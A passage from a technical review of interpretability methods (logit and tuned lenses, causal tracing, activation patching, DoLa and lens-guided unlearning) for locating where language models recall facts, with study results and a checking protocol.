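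Gupta and colleagues avoided the main problem by following only correct answers. They report layer 15 for single-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, about half of Gao's average of 30.8. A token that the model goes on to produce has to reach rank 1 eventually, and many of Gao's tokens do not. Correctness may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also differ in their questions and lenses.

Gao's figures show that in most of these base models, the first token of a reference answer rarely becomes visible before the last layer. They don't show what share of recalled facts appears late. Measuring that would require a separate emergence curve for the questions each model answers correctly, and a separate category for answers that are outside the top ten even in the final output.

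Gao also tested whether the final normalisation causes the late appearance. Removing it left the emergence points unchanged, which Gao takes as evidence that the effect comes from the hidden state itself. However, apart from the effect of its learned gains, Qwen's final normalisation can't change a token's rank, so the test would give this result whether or not Gao is right. Multiplying the normalised state by 1.5 raised the late share to 95.7%, which is harder to explain because this scaling should not change ranks either.

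It is easy to normalise the last hidden state twice by mistake, because common software returns it after the final normalisation and the logit lens then applies that normalisation again. Ruscio and Thompson did this in an earlier version of their paper. Their top token matched the model's real output only 16–88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 96–100% after they corrected the error. Comparing the last point of a curve with the model's actual logits catches this mistake.

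### Promoting candidates and choosing between them

Even when the correct answer appears at the final position, the model may not have selected it yet. This is easiest to see in questions with several correct answers. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept only the cases where all three answers were right, which left about 70% of the countries but only 10–15% of the artists and actors. They then projected the attention and MLP outputs onto the vocabulary at the position from which the model predicts each answer, using the final hidden state's normalisation factor for every projection.

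In the middle layers, attention outputs mainly raised the score of the subject's own name. From the middle layers onward, MLP outputs raised the scores of all three answers, including those the model had already given. For example, after the model had listed Beijing as a city in China, MLP outputs still raised the score of "Beijing" before it named a second city. From about layer 28 of 32, attention outputs gave negative scores to the answers already listed, and MLP outputs lowered their scores too. In the last few layers, both types of output raised the answers' scores again, especially those of answers not yet given.

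"Beijing" could therefore rank near the top at layer 27 even though later layers will rank another word above it. A rule based on when a word first enters the top ten shows when it becomes a candidate, which may be several layers before the model selects one.

Yan and Jia then blocked the final position's attention to the subject and measured how the MLP outputs changed. The MLP layers promoted the answers less, so they must use information that attention brings from the subject. This gives MLP layers a larger role than the three-step account does, in which attention extracts the answer. How much attention and MLP layers each contribute may depend on the relation, as attention outputs promoted the answers more clearly for cities than for songs or films.

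This leaves open whether the late MLP layers retrieve the answers or only amplify what is already in the hidden state. When Yan and Jia added noise to the subject and restored individual outputs, the MLP layers that mattered were the early ones at the subject and the late ones at the final position. The late effect fits either explanation. Yan and Jia acknowledge that retrieval and amplification are hard to separate, especially if the model stores the same knowledge in several places. If some retrieval happens late, a curve at the final position would reflect retrieval as well as the selection of an answer, but it still would not show where the model processes the subject.

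Multiple-choice questions show a similar sequence. Gupta and colleagues prompted four models with worked examples and tracked the possible answers, such as the letters A to D or the labels "positive" and "negative". All the possible answers rose to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the layers, and the later layers determined which one ranked highest. This makes Gao's sentiment control less informative, because both labels may be in the top ten before the model's answer is determined.

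The researchers confirmed the sequence without using a lens. They copied a hidden state from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question at the position that predicts the answer. The model still answered with one of the letters when they did this in an early layer, but with a sentiment label when they did it in a late layer. The layer where the behaviour changed matched the tuned-lens reading in three of the models. It did not match in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" often ranked near the top although it was not one of the options.

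The last layer can also lower the correct answer's score. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports this effect and suggests that it keeps the model from becoming overconfident. Some attention heads may dilute the answer by copying information from the first position, while the last MLP layer seems to push the prediction towards the average output over the training text. The researchers tested the MLP explanation only in GPT-2 models. Where the last layer has this effect, the answer's score peaks before the final output, so comparing only the last two layers would be misleading about when the model recalled the answer.

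### Correct and incorrect replies to known facts

If a model answers one version of a question correctly and another incorrectly, the error can't come from a complete lack of knowledge. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected such pairs from Llama-2-7B-chat, using about four wordings for each relation. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". When the prompt instead asked for his professional field and ended in "It is", the model replied that this was not clear from the biographical information provided.

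For each pair, the researchers projected the hidden state at the final position and tracked the correct token when the model answered correctly, the correct token when it failed, and the wrong token it produced. For each relation, they found the layer before the output where each kind of token most often ranked first or in the top five, then averaged these peak frequencies over all relations.

| Token followed | Ranked first | In the top five |
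|---|---|---|
| Correct token, correct reply | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Correct token, incorrect reply | 31.3% | 56.7% |
| Incorrect token, incorrect reply | 68.0% | 92.7% |

Most failures therefore seem to happen before the correct answer becomes a leading candidate at the final position. But Yu and colleagues' results for the related Llama-2 7B suggest that the model often has the relevant information at the subject and fails to turn it into an answer at the final position.

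In some failures, the correct answer's score rises at the final position and then falls. Jiang and colleagues projected the updates at that position onto the vocabulary and found that attention and MLP layers contributed about equally to correct answers, mostly around layer 20. In incorrect replies, the late MLP layers lowered the correct token's score and raised the wrong token's.

The curves for the tokens that the model produced also differed in shape between correct and incorrect answers. Correct answers typically rose steeply around layer 20 under both lenses. Incorrect ones became visible only in the last two layers under the logit lens, but the tuned lens often showed them well before layer 20. Jiang and colleagues interpret this early appearance as a guess that the model makes before it has finished processing the question. A simple classifier that they trained on the curves from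 both lenses distinguished correct from incorrect replies with 88% accuracy in Llama-2-7B-chat and 82% in Pythia-6.9B. The classifier needs curves only for the token that the model produced, so it can be used without knowing the correct answer.

However, the classifier may partly be detecting the type of word. When the researchers sorted about 200 incorrect replies by hand, only a little over half named a wrong entity. The others were irrelevant or expressed uncertainty, like the reply about Barrow, which began with "not". Gupta and colleagues found that under the tuned lens, function words such as articles and prepositions first reach rank 1 around layer 5, while nouns and verbs do so around layer 20. A reply that starts with a common word could therefore produce an early curve for reasons unrelated to failed recall. Testing the classifier only on replies that name an entity of the right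 type would show how much of its accuracy remains.

Ruscio and Thompson used a stricter test for whether a correct answer is readable when the model fails. They asked eight models 500 questions each from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, and counted as failures the cases where the correct first token was not the top-scoring content token in the final output. The answer counted as readable if the correct token's highest log probability in the layers from 40% to 90% of the network's depth was higher than the best score of every decoy. The decoys were the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. They control for the possibility that a question about a birthplace, for example, raises the scores of all city names.

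Under the logit lens, the correct token passed this test in 23–42% of failures, depending on the model. With eight decoys, a token with random scores would pass in one case in nine (11%). The same correction for chance used for Yu and colleagues' rank cut-off would leave about 14–35%. The correct token passed in 33–43% of failures under a tuned lens and 27–31% with a trained classifier, but in only 10–16% under all three methods. It therefore seems safe to conclude that some unselected answers are readable, but much less safe to classify an individual failure from one lens.

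Common words may have an advantage in the final choice. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final hidden states over all questions and found that this average state already favoured the wrong token in 67–82% of failures. Its scores also correlated with word frequency. But frequency was not the main obstacle, because removing the direction associated with it corrected only 2–5% of the failures.

A model can get the first token right and still answer incorrectly. When the researchers raised the correct first token's score to a level typical of successful answers, the model produced that token in 83–93% of failures but gave a fully correct answer in only 31–38%. A first-token curve therefore can't show whether the model will finish the answer correctly.

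### Variation between models and the DoLa method

Final-position curves also differ between models, which matters for methods that rely on their shape. DoLa is a decoding method intended to make answers more factual. It assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually through the layers, so that a token whose probability rises between an early layer and the last one is more likely to be true. At each step, DoLa picks the candidate layer $P$ whose predictions differ most from those of the last layer $L$. It then scores each plausible token by the log of its probability in layer $L$ divided by its probability in layer $P$. For a correct token $c$ and a wrong token $w$, the difference in scores is

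$$\log\frac{q_L(c)}{q_L(w)} - \log\frac{q_P(c)}{q_P(w)}$$

If the early layer gives both tokens about the same probability, the second term is close to zero and DoLa leaves their order unchanged.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. In its TruthfulQA plots, correct and incorrect tokens both had low probabilities until they rose sharply at the same layer, which suggests that the early layers give DoLa little useful information. The plots alone don't prove this, because a tenfold difference between two tiny probabilities changes a DoLa score by 2.3 but is too small to see on the plots.

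The accuracy results are more direct evidence. On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of questions for which the model preferred the correct option from 26% to 32% in Llama 1 7B, the family on which its developers had tested it, and from 23% to 26% in Pythia-6.9B. It made no difference in five models and lowered accuracy in the other three, for example from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. These results use the best settings found for each model. On FACTOR, another factual benchmark, Llama 1 gained five points, Pythia lost three and the others changed by no more than one.

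Part of DoLa's original success came from a scoring error. Its developers had added up the raw scores of an answer's tokens without converting them to probabilities. Since these scores were all positive, longer answers had an advantage, and in TruthfulQA the correct answer is sometimes the longest. Da Silva and colleagues could use the same error to raise accuracy without comparing any layers, by adding a constant to the last layer's logits. After they fixed the scoring, the share of probability that Llama 1 7B gave to correct answers under DoLa fell from 64% to 52%, still above the 41% without DoLa.

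Gao reports a larger gain in Qwen2.5-7B, where DoLa raised accuracy from 22% to 28%. Gao proposes using DoLa when the share of late answers is above about 80%, and otherwise using a method that adds a steering vector to the hidden states. This threshold is based on three models. Only Qwen2.5-7B was above it, and there DoLa's advantage over the other method was not statistically significant. In the slightly older Qwen 2 7B, Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa lowered accuracy from 39% to 37%. They put six examples in each prompt, which may help explain why their baseline was much higher than Gao's.

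The difference between the curves has no good explanation yet. Gao suggests that Mistral's low share of late answers could come from its sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each position can look, but notes that this is only a correlation. Mistral-7B's window covers 4,096 tokens, far more than a TruthfulQA question, so it wouldn't block anything in these prompts and could matter only through its effect on training. Da Silva and colleagues compared features such as layer count, attention type and vocabulary size, and found none that predicted how well their steering methods worked.

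Gemma 2 9B was the clearest outlier in their curves, with a top-token probability close to 1 in the early layers. They point out that Google trained it by distillation, so it learned from a larger model's predictions. Another possible explanation is that Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so projecting an early hidden state onto the vocabulary may return the current input token with high confidence.

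The second stage of pretraining, in which developers often switch to higher-quality text, is unlikely to explain the late rise in OLMo, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. OLMo already showed the rise after 100 billion tokens, and its curves were similar at the end of both stages. The second stage could still explain a late rise in other models.

The timing may partly depend on how strongly each layer changes the hidden state. Da Silva and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call apathy, where $r$ is the current hidden state and $h$ is the update from an attention or MLP layer:

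$$A(r,h) = \big(1 + \cos(r,h)\big)\big(\lVert r\rVert - \lVert h\rVert\big)$$

Apathy is high when the update is much smaller than the hidden state and points in a similar direction. It stayed low for longer in some models than in others, and seemed to start rising at about the layer where the predicted token's probability rose. Two models could therefore retrieve a fact at the same depth but show the answer in different layers, because one keeps making large changes to the hidden state for longer.

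## Checking the reading against interventions

Suppose a projection at the last subject token picks out layers 21 to 30 of a 32-layer model. If the model processes "Beats Music" there, then replacing the MLP outputs in those layers with the ones it computes for "Toyota" should make "Apple" much less likely, and the same replacement in other layers should matter less. Damage almost anywhere in a network can lower the probability of a correct answer, so a drop after changing layers 21 to 30 is weak evidence without a comparison to other layers, such as 1 to 10.

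### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method behind several of the results above. They ran the model three times for each fact:

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its hidden states, attention outputs and MLP outputs.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
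3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace one hidden state with the saved one from the clean run. The later layers then continue from there as usual.

The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability of the answer that it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE}(x_i^l) = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{answer})$$

They traced 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones. At the last subject token, the hidden state after layer 15 had the largest average effect, 8.7 percentage points. (The paper numbers layers from 0, and its appendix implies a smaller effect of about 6.5 points.)

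Restoring the output of a single MLP layer had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten consecutive layers at a time. Restoring layers 13 to 22 had the largest effect at the last subject token, recovering 6.6 points, compared with at most 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. At the final position, attention outputs mattered more, with the largest effect in a window centred on layer 32.

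Individual facts vary a lot around these averages. Using the best MLP window for each fact raised the answer's probability to 23.6% on average, close to the clean 27.0%, whereas using the single best window for all facts raised it to only 15.0%. The decisive token also isn't always the last one in the subject. For "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi Electric", the states that restored the answer were at "Windows" and "Mitsubishi".

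Geva and colleagues' projections of the same model point to later layers, since the attributes rate was highest in the upper half of the network. The MLP outputs that most help restore an answer therefore come mostly before the layers where words about the subject become readable. This order is consistent with the damage caused by knocking out early MLP layers.

Causal tracing doesn't pinpoint the computation either. Restoring a hidden state brings back everything the clean run computed up to that layer. In the first layers this recovers little, because the last token of the name has not yet received information from the other tokens, which are still noisy. In late layers the restoration comes too late, because attention has already carried information from the noisy states to the final position. The peak at layer 15 probably reflects a balance between these two effects.

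MLP outputs are better suited to locating computation, but they also depend on earlier layers. If layer 5 had already computed that the Space Needle is in Seattle and layer 17 only added a stronger copy of that information, restoring layer 17's output could still recover the answer "Seattle".

Meng and colleagues also severed the MLP layers by keeping their outputs at that token noisy. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, but states from higher layers restored the answer almost as well as before. This suggests that the MLP layers in between turn the name into something the rest of the model can use.

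### How noise and window width affect the result

Causal tracing needs strong noise. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, because noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings lowered the answer's probability too little for them to measure what restored it. Such strong noise gives the model inputs unlike any it received in training.

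*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared noise with a gentler corruption, which swaps the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" might become "The Colosseum is in". The researchers used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five MLP layers at a time in the same 48-layer GPT-2. They found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was barely visible with swapped subjects. Across different window widths, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

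They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, although their evidence for this comes from attention heads in a different task. Another possible explanation is that a swap preserves whatever the two subjects have in common. After a swap, the restored MLP outputs only need to distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum, while after adding noise they also need to supply the information that the subject is a landmark. The noise peak would then partly show where the model recognises the type of subject. However, swaps gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks.

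The width of the window also matters, because a peak from a ten-layer window is a finding about the ten layers as a group. If only layer 17 had any effect, Meng and colleagues' curve would be high for all windows centred on layers 12 to 21, since each of them includes layer 17. Narrower windows locate an effect more precisely but may miss it. *Towards Best Practices* also found that restoring several layers together gave a more pronounced peak than adding up the effects of restoring each one separately.

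Despite these problems, the general pattern has also appeared in other models. Meng and colleagues found it in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers at the last subject token seemed to play a larger role there. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* found MLP outputs dominant at the last subject token and attention outputs important at the final position. But both studies used much the same procedure, so the noise could have affected both results.

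### The Hydra effect

One can compare projections and interventions directly at the final position, because both can measure how much a layer contributes to the answer's logit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, did this for every attention and MLP layer of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They projected each layer's output with a fixed normalisation factor and recorded the score of the model's top token. Then they replaced that output with those from 15 other prompts and measured how much the token's logit changed.

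The projected score approximates the layer's direct causal effect, while the replacement measures its total effect, including the responses of all later layers. The total effect should be at least as large, since removing a layer's output also disrupts the layers that use it.

The results mostly contradicted this expectation. The two measures agreed only in the last layers, where few layers remain to respond. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so a projection would not have shown their importance. For most prompts and layers, however, the projected score was larger than the effect of the replacement.

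This happened because later layers compensated. For example, after the researchers replaced an attention output in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Later MLP layers also compensated, lowering the top token's score less than they normally did when an attention layer had stopped raising it.

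In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the logit of "Apple". If that layer is removed, another attention layer adds an extra 1.2, and the MLP layers subtract 0.9 less than usual. The logit then falls by only 0.9, even though the projected contribution of 3 was accurate.

Compensation was very regular in some layers. At layer 23, a linear fit on the attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response to its removal. Almost all of that response came from MLP layers that stopped lowering the score. When attention layers earlier in the network were removed, other attention layers contributed more of the response. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, so training with missing components can't explain the effect.

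A small drop in performance after knocking out a layer is weak evidence that the layer is unimportant. The knockout measures how well the model performs without the layer, so the projection may still correctly show what the layer contributes in normal operation.

This comparison isn't possible at the last subject token, where no layer contributes directly to the answer's logit.

### Contributions that later layers erase

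Compensation appears when someone removes a component. A projection can also mislead in an ordinary run, if a later component cancels what an earlier one wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model. They tracked how much of a component's output $b$ remained in the hidden state $x$ with the projection ratio:

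$$\mathrm{PR}(x,b) = \frac{x\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if the hidden state contains the whole output and 0 if none of it remains in the output's direction. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output. When the researchers stopped these six heads from receiving the first head's output, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were opposing that output in response to it, not by coincidence.

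Janiak and colleagues built four prompts to test whether this erasure could mislead direct logit attribution. In one, something was in the cupboard "either on the top or on the", and the model predicted "bottom". Direct logit attribution attributed a large share of the model's preference for "bottom" over "top" to the first-layer head. But the head's apparent contribution stayed the same when the researchers fed it unrelated text, so it favoured "bottom" regardless of the prompt. Later heads mostly cancelled this effect.

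The study covers one head in a very small model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The shuffled-answer control described earlier would expose a head that always favours "bottom", because the head would also favour it on prompts with other answers. Janiak and colleagues similarly recommend varying the prompts and their correct answers, and adding patching experiments.

A broader kind of cancellation is common in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared each layer's total update with the next layer's over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring updates pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other. If two neighbouring updates have the same length,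 a cosine of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of the first.

MLP layers seem to do most of the cancelling. Their outputs tended to oppose both the previous layer's MLP output and the attention output just before them, while attention outputs tended to reinforce each other. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network, where researchers usually look for subject processing.

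Patrawala and colleagues examined how a layer responds to small changes in its input and found that it almost completely cancelled some of the main directions in the previous layer's update and amplified others. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this. If they are right, a word that ranks high in one MLP output may be a candidate that the next layer removes.

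GPT-2 did not show the pattern. Much of the evidence that MLP outputs enrich the subject comes from GPT-2, so interpreting single MLP outputs may be riskier in Llama or Qwen. One easy check is to project the sum of two neighbouring layers' updates. Another is to see whether the word keeps its score in the hidden state after the next layer.

### Grafting states into a model that never learned the fact

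When causal tracing restores a hidden state, the later layers belong to a model that has already learned the fact, so they may supply information that the restored state lacks. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by moving hidden states into a second model that had never learned the facts.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. One copy, the target model, was trained on the full set. The other, the oracle, was trained without the questions about 5% of the authors. For each token of each answer left out of the oracle's training, the researchers gave both models the question and the correct answer up to that token. They then replaced the oracle's hidden state at the final position with the target model's state from the same layer and ran the oracle's remaining layers.

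On its own, the oracle predicted 61% of the tokens correctly. It could do this without information about the authors, because many answer tokens repeat the question or follow from the words before them. With a grafted state, its accuracy rose to 100%.

The 100% is less remarkable than it sounds. After a graft in the last layer, the oracle only has to apply its output step, so it was almost bound to succeed at some depth. It is more informative to ask how early the grafts begin to work. Kim and colleagues define the formation–readout boundary as the first layer from which grafts succeed in that layer and every later one. If $x^k$ is the target model's hidden state after layer $k$, and $\tilde M_{k+1:L}$ stands for the oracle's remaining layers and output step, then the boundary for an answer token $t$ is

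$$\ell^{*} = \min\Big\{\ell : \arg\max_v \big[\tilde M_{k+1:L}(x^k)\big]_v = t \ \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\Big\}$$

Before the boundary, the target model is still forming the answer. After it, the remaining layers need only general skills that the oracle also has. They may still affect the answer, for example by turning a state that favours several names into a clear choice, as long as this takes no knowledge of the missing authors. The boundary varied widely between answer tokens from the same dataset and model.

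Someone who wants to remove a fact from a model normally has no oracle for the boundary, so Kim and colleagues estimate it with the logit lens. They take the first layer from which the answer token stays at rank 1. This is the "entry without leaving" rule from the invented 12-layer example, with the strictest possible threshold.

To test how well lenses find the true boundary, Kim and colleagues labelled each hidden state by whether it came before the boundary, then scored it by the logit the lens gave the answer token. They compared lenses by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen state from the boundary or later scores higher than a randomly chosen earlier state. The logit lens had the highest AUROC, ahead of the tuned lens and the J-lens. Kim and colleagues suggest that the two trained lenses can predict the answer before the model has finished forming it. That would make them worse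 at finding this boundary, but not necessarily worse at detecting early traces of a fact.

AUROC doesn't measure how many layers lie between the estimated and true boundaries. A score that simply rises with depth would also get a fairly high AUROC, because states beyond the boundary come from later layers. Using the layer number itself as a baseline score would show how much the lens adds.

Kim and colleagues then used the estimate in TULIP, a method for making models forget facts. TULIP trains the model so that the normalised hidden state at the estimated boundary becomes perpendicular to the answer token's column of the unembedding matrix. A second term in the training objective keeps hidden states for other questions unchanged.

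In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the state exactly at the estimated boundary produced the best forgetting, and changing it at an earlier or later layer worked less well. This is probably because later layers can rebuild the answer after an early change, while a late change also alters layers that other answers need for readout. Using one fixed layer for all inputs worked best near the end of the network, but not as well as choosing a layer for each input. Each of these comparisons comes from a single training run.

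The result is weaker evidence for the lens than it seems, because the method uses the unembedding matrix both to find the layer and to define what to remove there. The two are therefore likely to fit best at the estimated boundary. The chosen layers also helped four other forgetting methods, which is stronger evidence because their objectives do not use the answer's direction. Forget quality rose from 0.09 to 0.39 for one and from 0.39 to 0.55 for another. Shuffling the chosen layers among inputs would show whether these gains depend on using each answer's own boundary.

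The forget quality score measures how hard it is to tell the edited model from the oracle. It is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how strongly the two models prefer correct answers to wrong ones. A value near 1 means the test found almost no difference. Each cell below gives the score for TULIP, then the best score among five other methods, averaged over three runs.

| Model | 1% of authors | 5% of authors | 10% of authors |
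|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97, 0.84 | 0.89, 0.54 | 0.72, 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.77, 0.64 | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.16, 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.75, 0.44 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.51, 0.11 |

TULIP did best in eight of the nine cases. The scores fall as the number of authors grows, but this doesn't prove that larger sets are harder to forget, because p-values also tend to fall when a test has more data. TULIP largely preserved other knowledge, scoring 0.94 or 0.95 on the remaining questions and real-world facts in the 8B model.

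On PISTOL, a set of questions about invented contracts, TULIP scored between 0.75 and 0.80 in three models. The best other method reached 0.25 in Llama2-7B and 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B, but tied with TULIP in Qwen3-4B.

The researchers also tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then tested the model with four-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell from 42.7% to 26.7%, about the same as with the best alternative method. On biosecurity questions it fell from 64.7% to 37.0%, compared with 45.2% for the next best method. Removing the biosecurity knowledge also lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 58.9% to 52.8%.

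Forgetting in the 8B model mostly survived rephrased questions, with a forget quality of 0.81 on the 5% set. But storing the model's weights with only four bits each lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.30, so the forgetting is not very robust.

The grafts all replaced the state at the final position, from which the model predicts the next token, and the lens read that same state. The results support the logit lens as a way to find where an answer is ready for output, but they don't test the last subject token. Some of the questions don't name the author, but give a birthplace and date of birth and ask for the name.

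The same is true of a study that made the swap in the opposite direction. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) put hidden states from a model that had never learned the facts into one that had, at the positions that predict the answer. They call a layer "knowledge-encoding" if the swap at that layer lowers the average log probability of the answer's tokens by more than 0.05. The name can mislead, because a layer can meet the criterion without contributing anything itself.

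Lee and colleagues then inserted states from models that had supposedly forgotten the facts, and scored how much knowledge remained. They tested the score on 60 small Llama models, half of which had learned the facts. It distinguished the two halves with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.927 for a similar score based on the logit lens. The lens is therefore a good guide to whether an answer is present at these positions, but patching is better. One reason is that forgetting methods can shift hidden states so that the lens can no longer decode them but the original model's later layers still can.

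### A protocol for checking a layer range

These studies suggest a way to check a range found by projection at the last subject token.

1. Choose the range on one set of facts and test it on another. Write down the exact layers before running any intervention.
2. Pair each subject with a similar one that has a different answer and the same number of tokens, such as two companies with different owners. Run both prompts and save the MLP outputs at the last subject token.
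3. Insert the first subject's MLP outputs from the chosen range into the second subject's run. Measure how far the logit difference between the two answers moves towards the first, as a share of the full difference between the runs. Repeat this for every other window of the same width.
4. Make the opposite swap as well, from the second subject's run into the first, to test whether the outputs are necessary as well as sufficient.
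5. Repeat the swaps with narrower and wider windows. If the best layers move a lot, report the uncertainty instead of a precise range.
6. If a swap has little effect, project the later layers again to see whether they have compensated. Swapping the chosen range together with the layers that respond can reveal an effect that neither has alone.
7. Run the same swaps at the other subject tokens and at the final position. Report the results for each fact as well as the average.

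Suppose the projection points to layers 20 to 24, but swapping them moves the logit difference by only 10%, while swapping layers 5 to 9 moves it by 60%. Then the projection has probably found where the fact becomes readable, and the model does more of the relevant processing earlier. If swapping layers 20 to 24 moves it by 60% and no other window comes close, the intervention supports the projected range, although those layers may still depend on information from earlier ones.

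One could make the check stricter by teaching invented facts to one copy of a model and grafting its hidden states into another copy that never learned them, at the last subject token instead of the final position. If grafts from layer 8 onwards make the second copy answer correctly, the state at the subject already contains the missing knowledge after layer 8, whether or not a projection can read it there. A failed graft would be harder to interpret, because the second copy's attention layers may not have learned to extract the new fact.

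## Early layers and the lenses built to read them

The logit lens works worst in the early layers, where many interventions suggest the model processes a fact's subject. Researchers have developed several other lenses that might reveal what these layers hold. Most of them apply an extra calculation to the hidden state before scoring words, which can add information the model had not yet computed.

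### What a failed early reading looks like

Logit-lens readings of early layers fail in several ways. On a passage that Belrose and colleagues fed to GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top word was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers, so a reading at "Music" might return "Music". Gupta and colleagues found that early readings in the four models they studied consisted mostly of rare tokens. They suggest that this is because most of the vocabulary is rare, in which case the readings are little better than random picks.

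Someone tracking "Apple" through such layers would see a flat curve at a poor rank, followed by a sudden rise. But the model can retrieve the fact while the curve is still flat. Suppose hidden states have two entries and the unembedding column for "Apple" is (1, 0). The MLP in layer 3 retrieves the owner of Beats Music and writes (0, 3). The MLP in layer 9 then copies the second entry into the first. The projected score for "Apple" is 0 until layer 9 and 3 afterwards, although the model retrieved the fact in layer 3 and would lose it without that layer.

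Belrose and colleagues found signs that real models change their format in this way. They compared how the entries of the hidden state vary together in different layers, and found that the patterns differed more between layers that were further apart. The pattern often changed sharply at the last layer, the only one whose output the unembedding matrix normally receives. In Pythia 12B, two entries had such extreme values starting at layer 4 that they dominated the comparison until the researchers removed them.

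### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues developed to deal with this drift, translates each layer's hidden states before applying the output step:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l\,x + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ changes the coordinates. The logit lens treats all later updates as zero, and the vector $b_l$ replaces that zero. The researchers keep the model unchanged and fit one matrix and one vector per layer on ordinary text, minimising the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final output.

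This corrects the logit lens's strong bias towards some words over others. To measure the bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many positions and compared the averages with those of the final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens differed from the final output by 4 to 5 bits, and the tuned lens differed by much less. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, even though Pythia 12B is about 75 times as large.

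Belrose et al. (2023) tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's output, then removed each one from the model. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the hidden state's values along the ten most influential directions with values from other text and checked whether the lens's and the model's predictions shifted in the same way. The tuned lens matched the model somewhat better than the logit lens did in every layer, but both matched it less closely in the early layers than in the late ones.

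The main problem with using the tuned lens to locate subject processing is its training target. At "Music", the target is the model's prediction of the next word, such as "is", so training does little to make the lens bring out "Apple". At the final position, the lens can show an answer before the model has computed it, because it may learn which outputs usually follow from certain kinds of early state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, saw this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question about the colour of Mars that did not name the planet, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, but it never ranked the intermediate step, "Mars", first.

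Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the network, $A_l$ was close to the identity matrix, and that without $b_l$ the tuned lens gave almost the same readings as the logit lens. Since $b_l$ is the same for every input, the tuned lens's advantage in these layers came from a fixed bias toward certain words rather than from the hidden state.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the common words in the tuned lens's early readings come from the model itself, which starts with statistical guesses. In Pythia-6.9B, they found that the average probability the lens gave each word in the early layers was close to that word's average probability in the final output. They also retrained the lens after reducing the influence of "the" on its training by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers.

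Neither check rules out a fixed preference. A lens that always returned average word frequencies, whatever its input, would pass the first check perfectly. In the second, training may have raised "the" along with similar words, such as "a". A more direct test would be to shuffle the hidden states among prompts and see whether the readings change. The two groups also studied different models, so both could be right about their own. In either case, an early reading full of common words gives no information about what the model knows about the subject.

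### Reading a state inside another prompt

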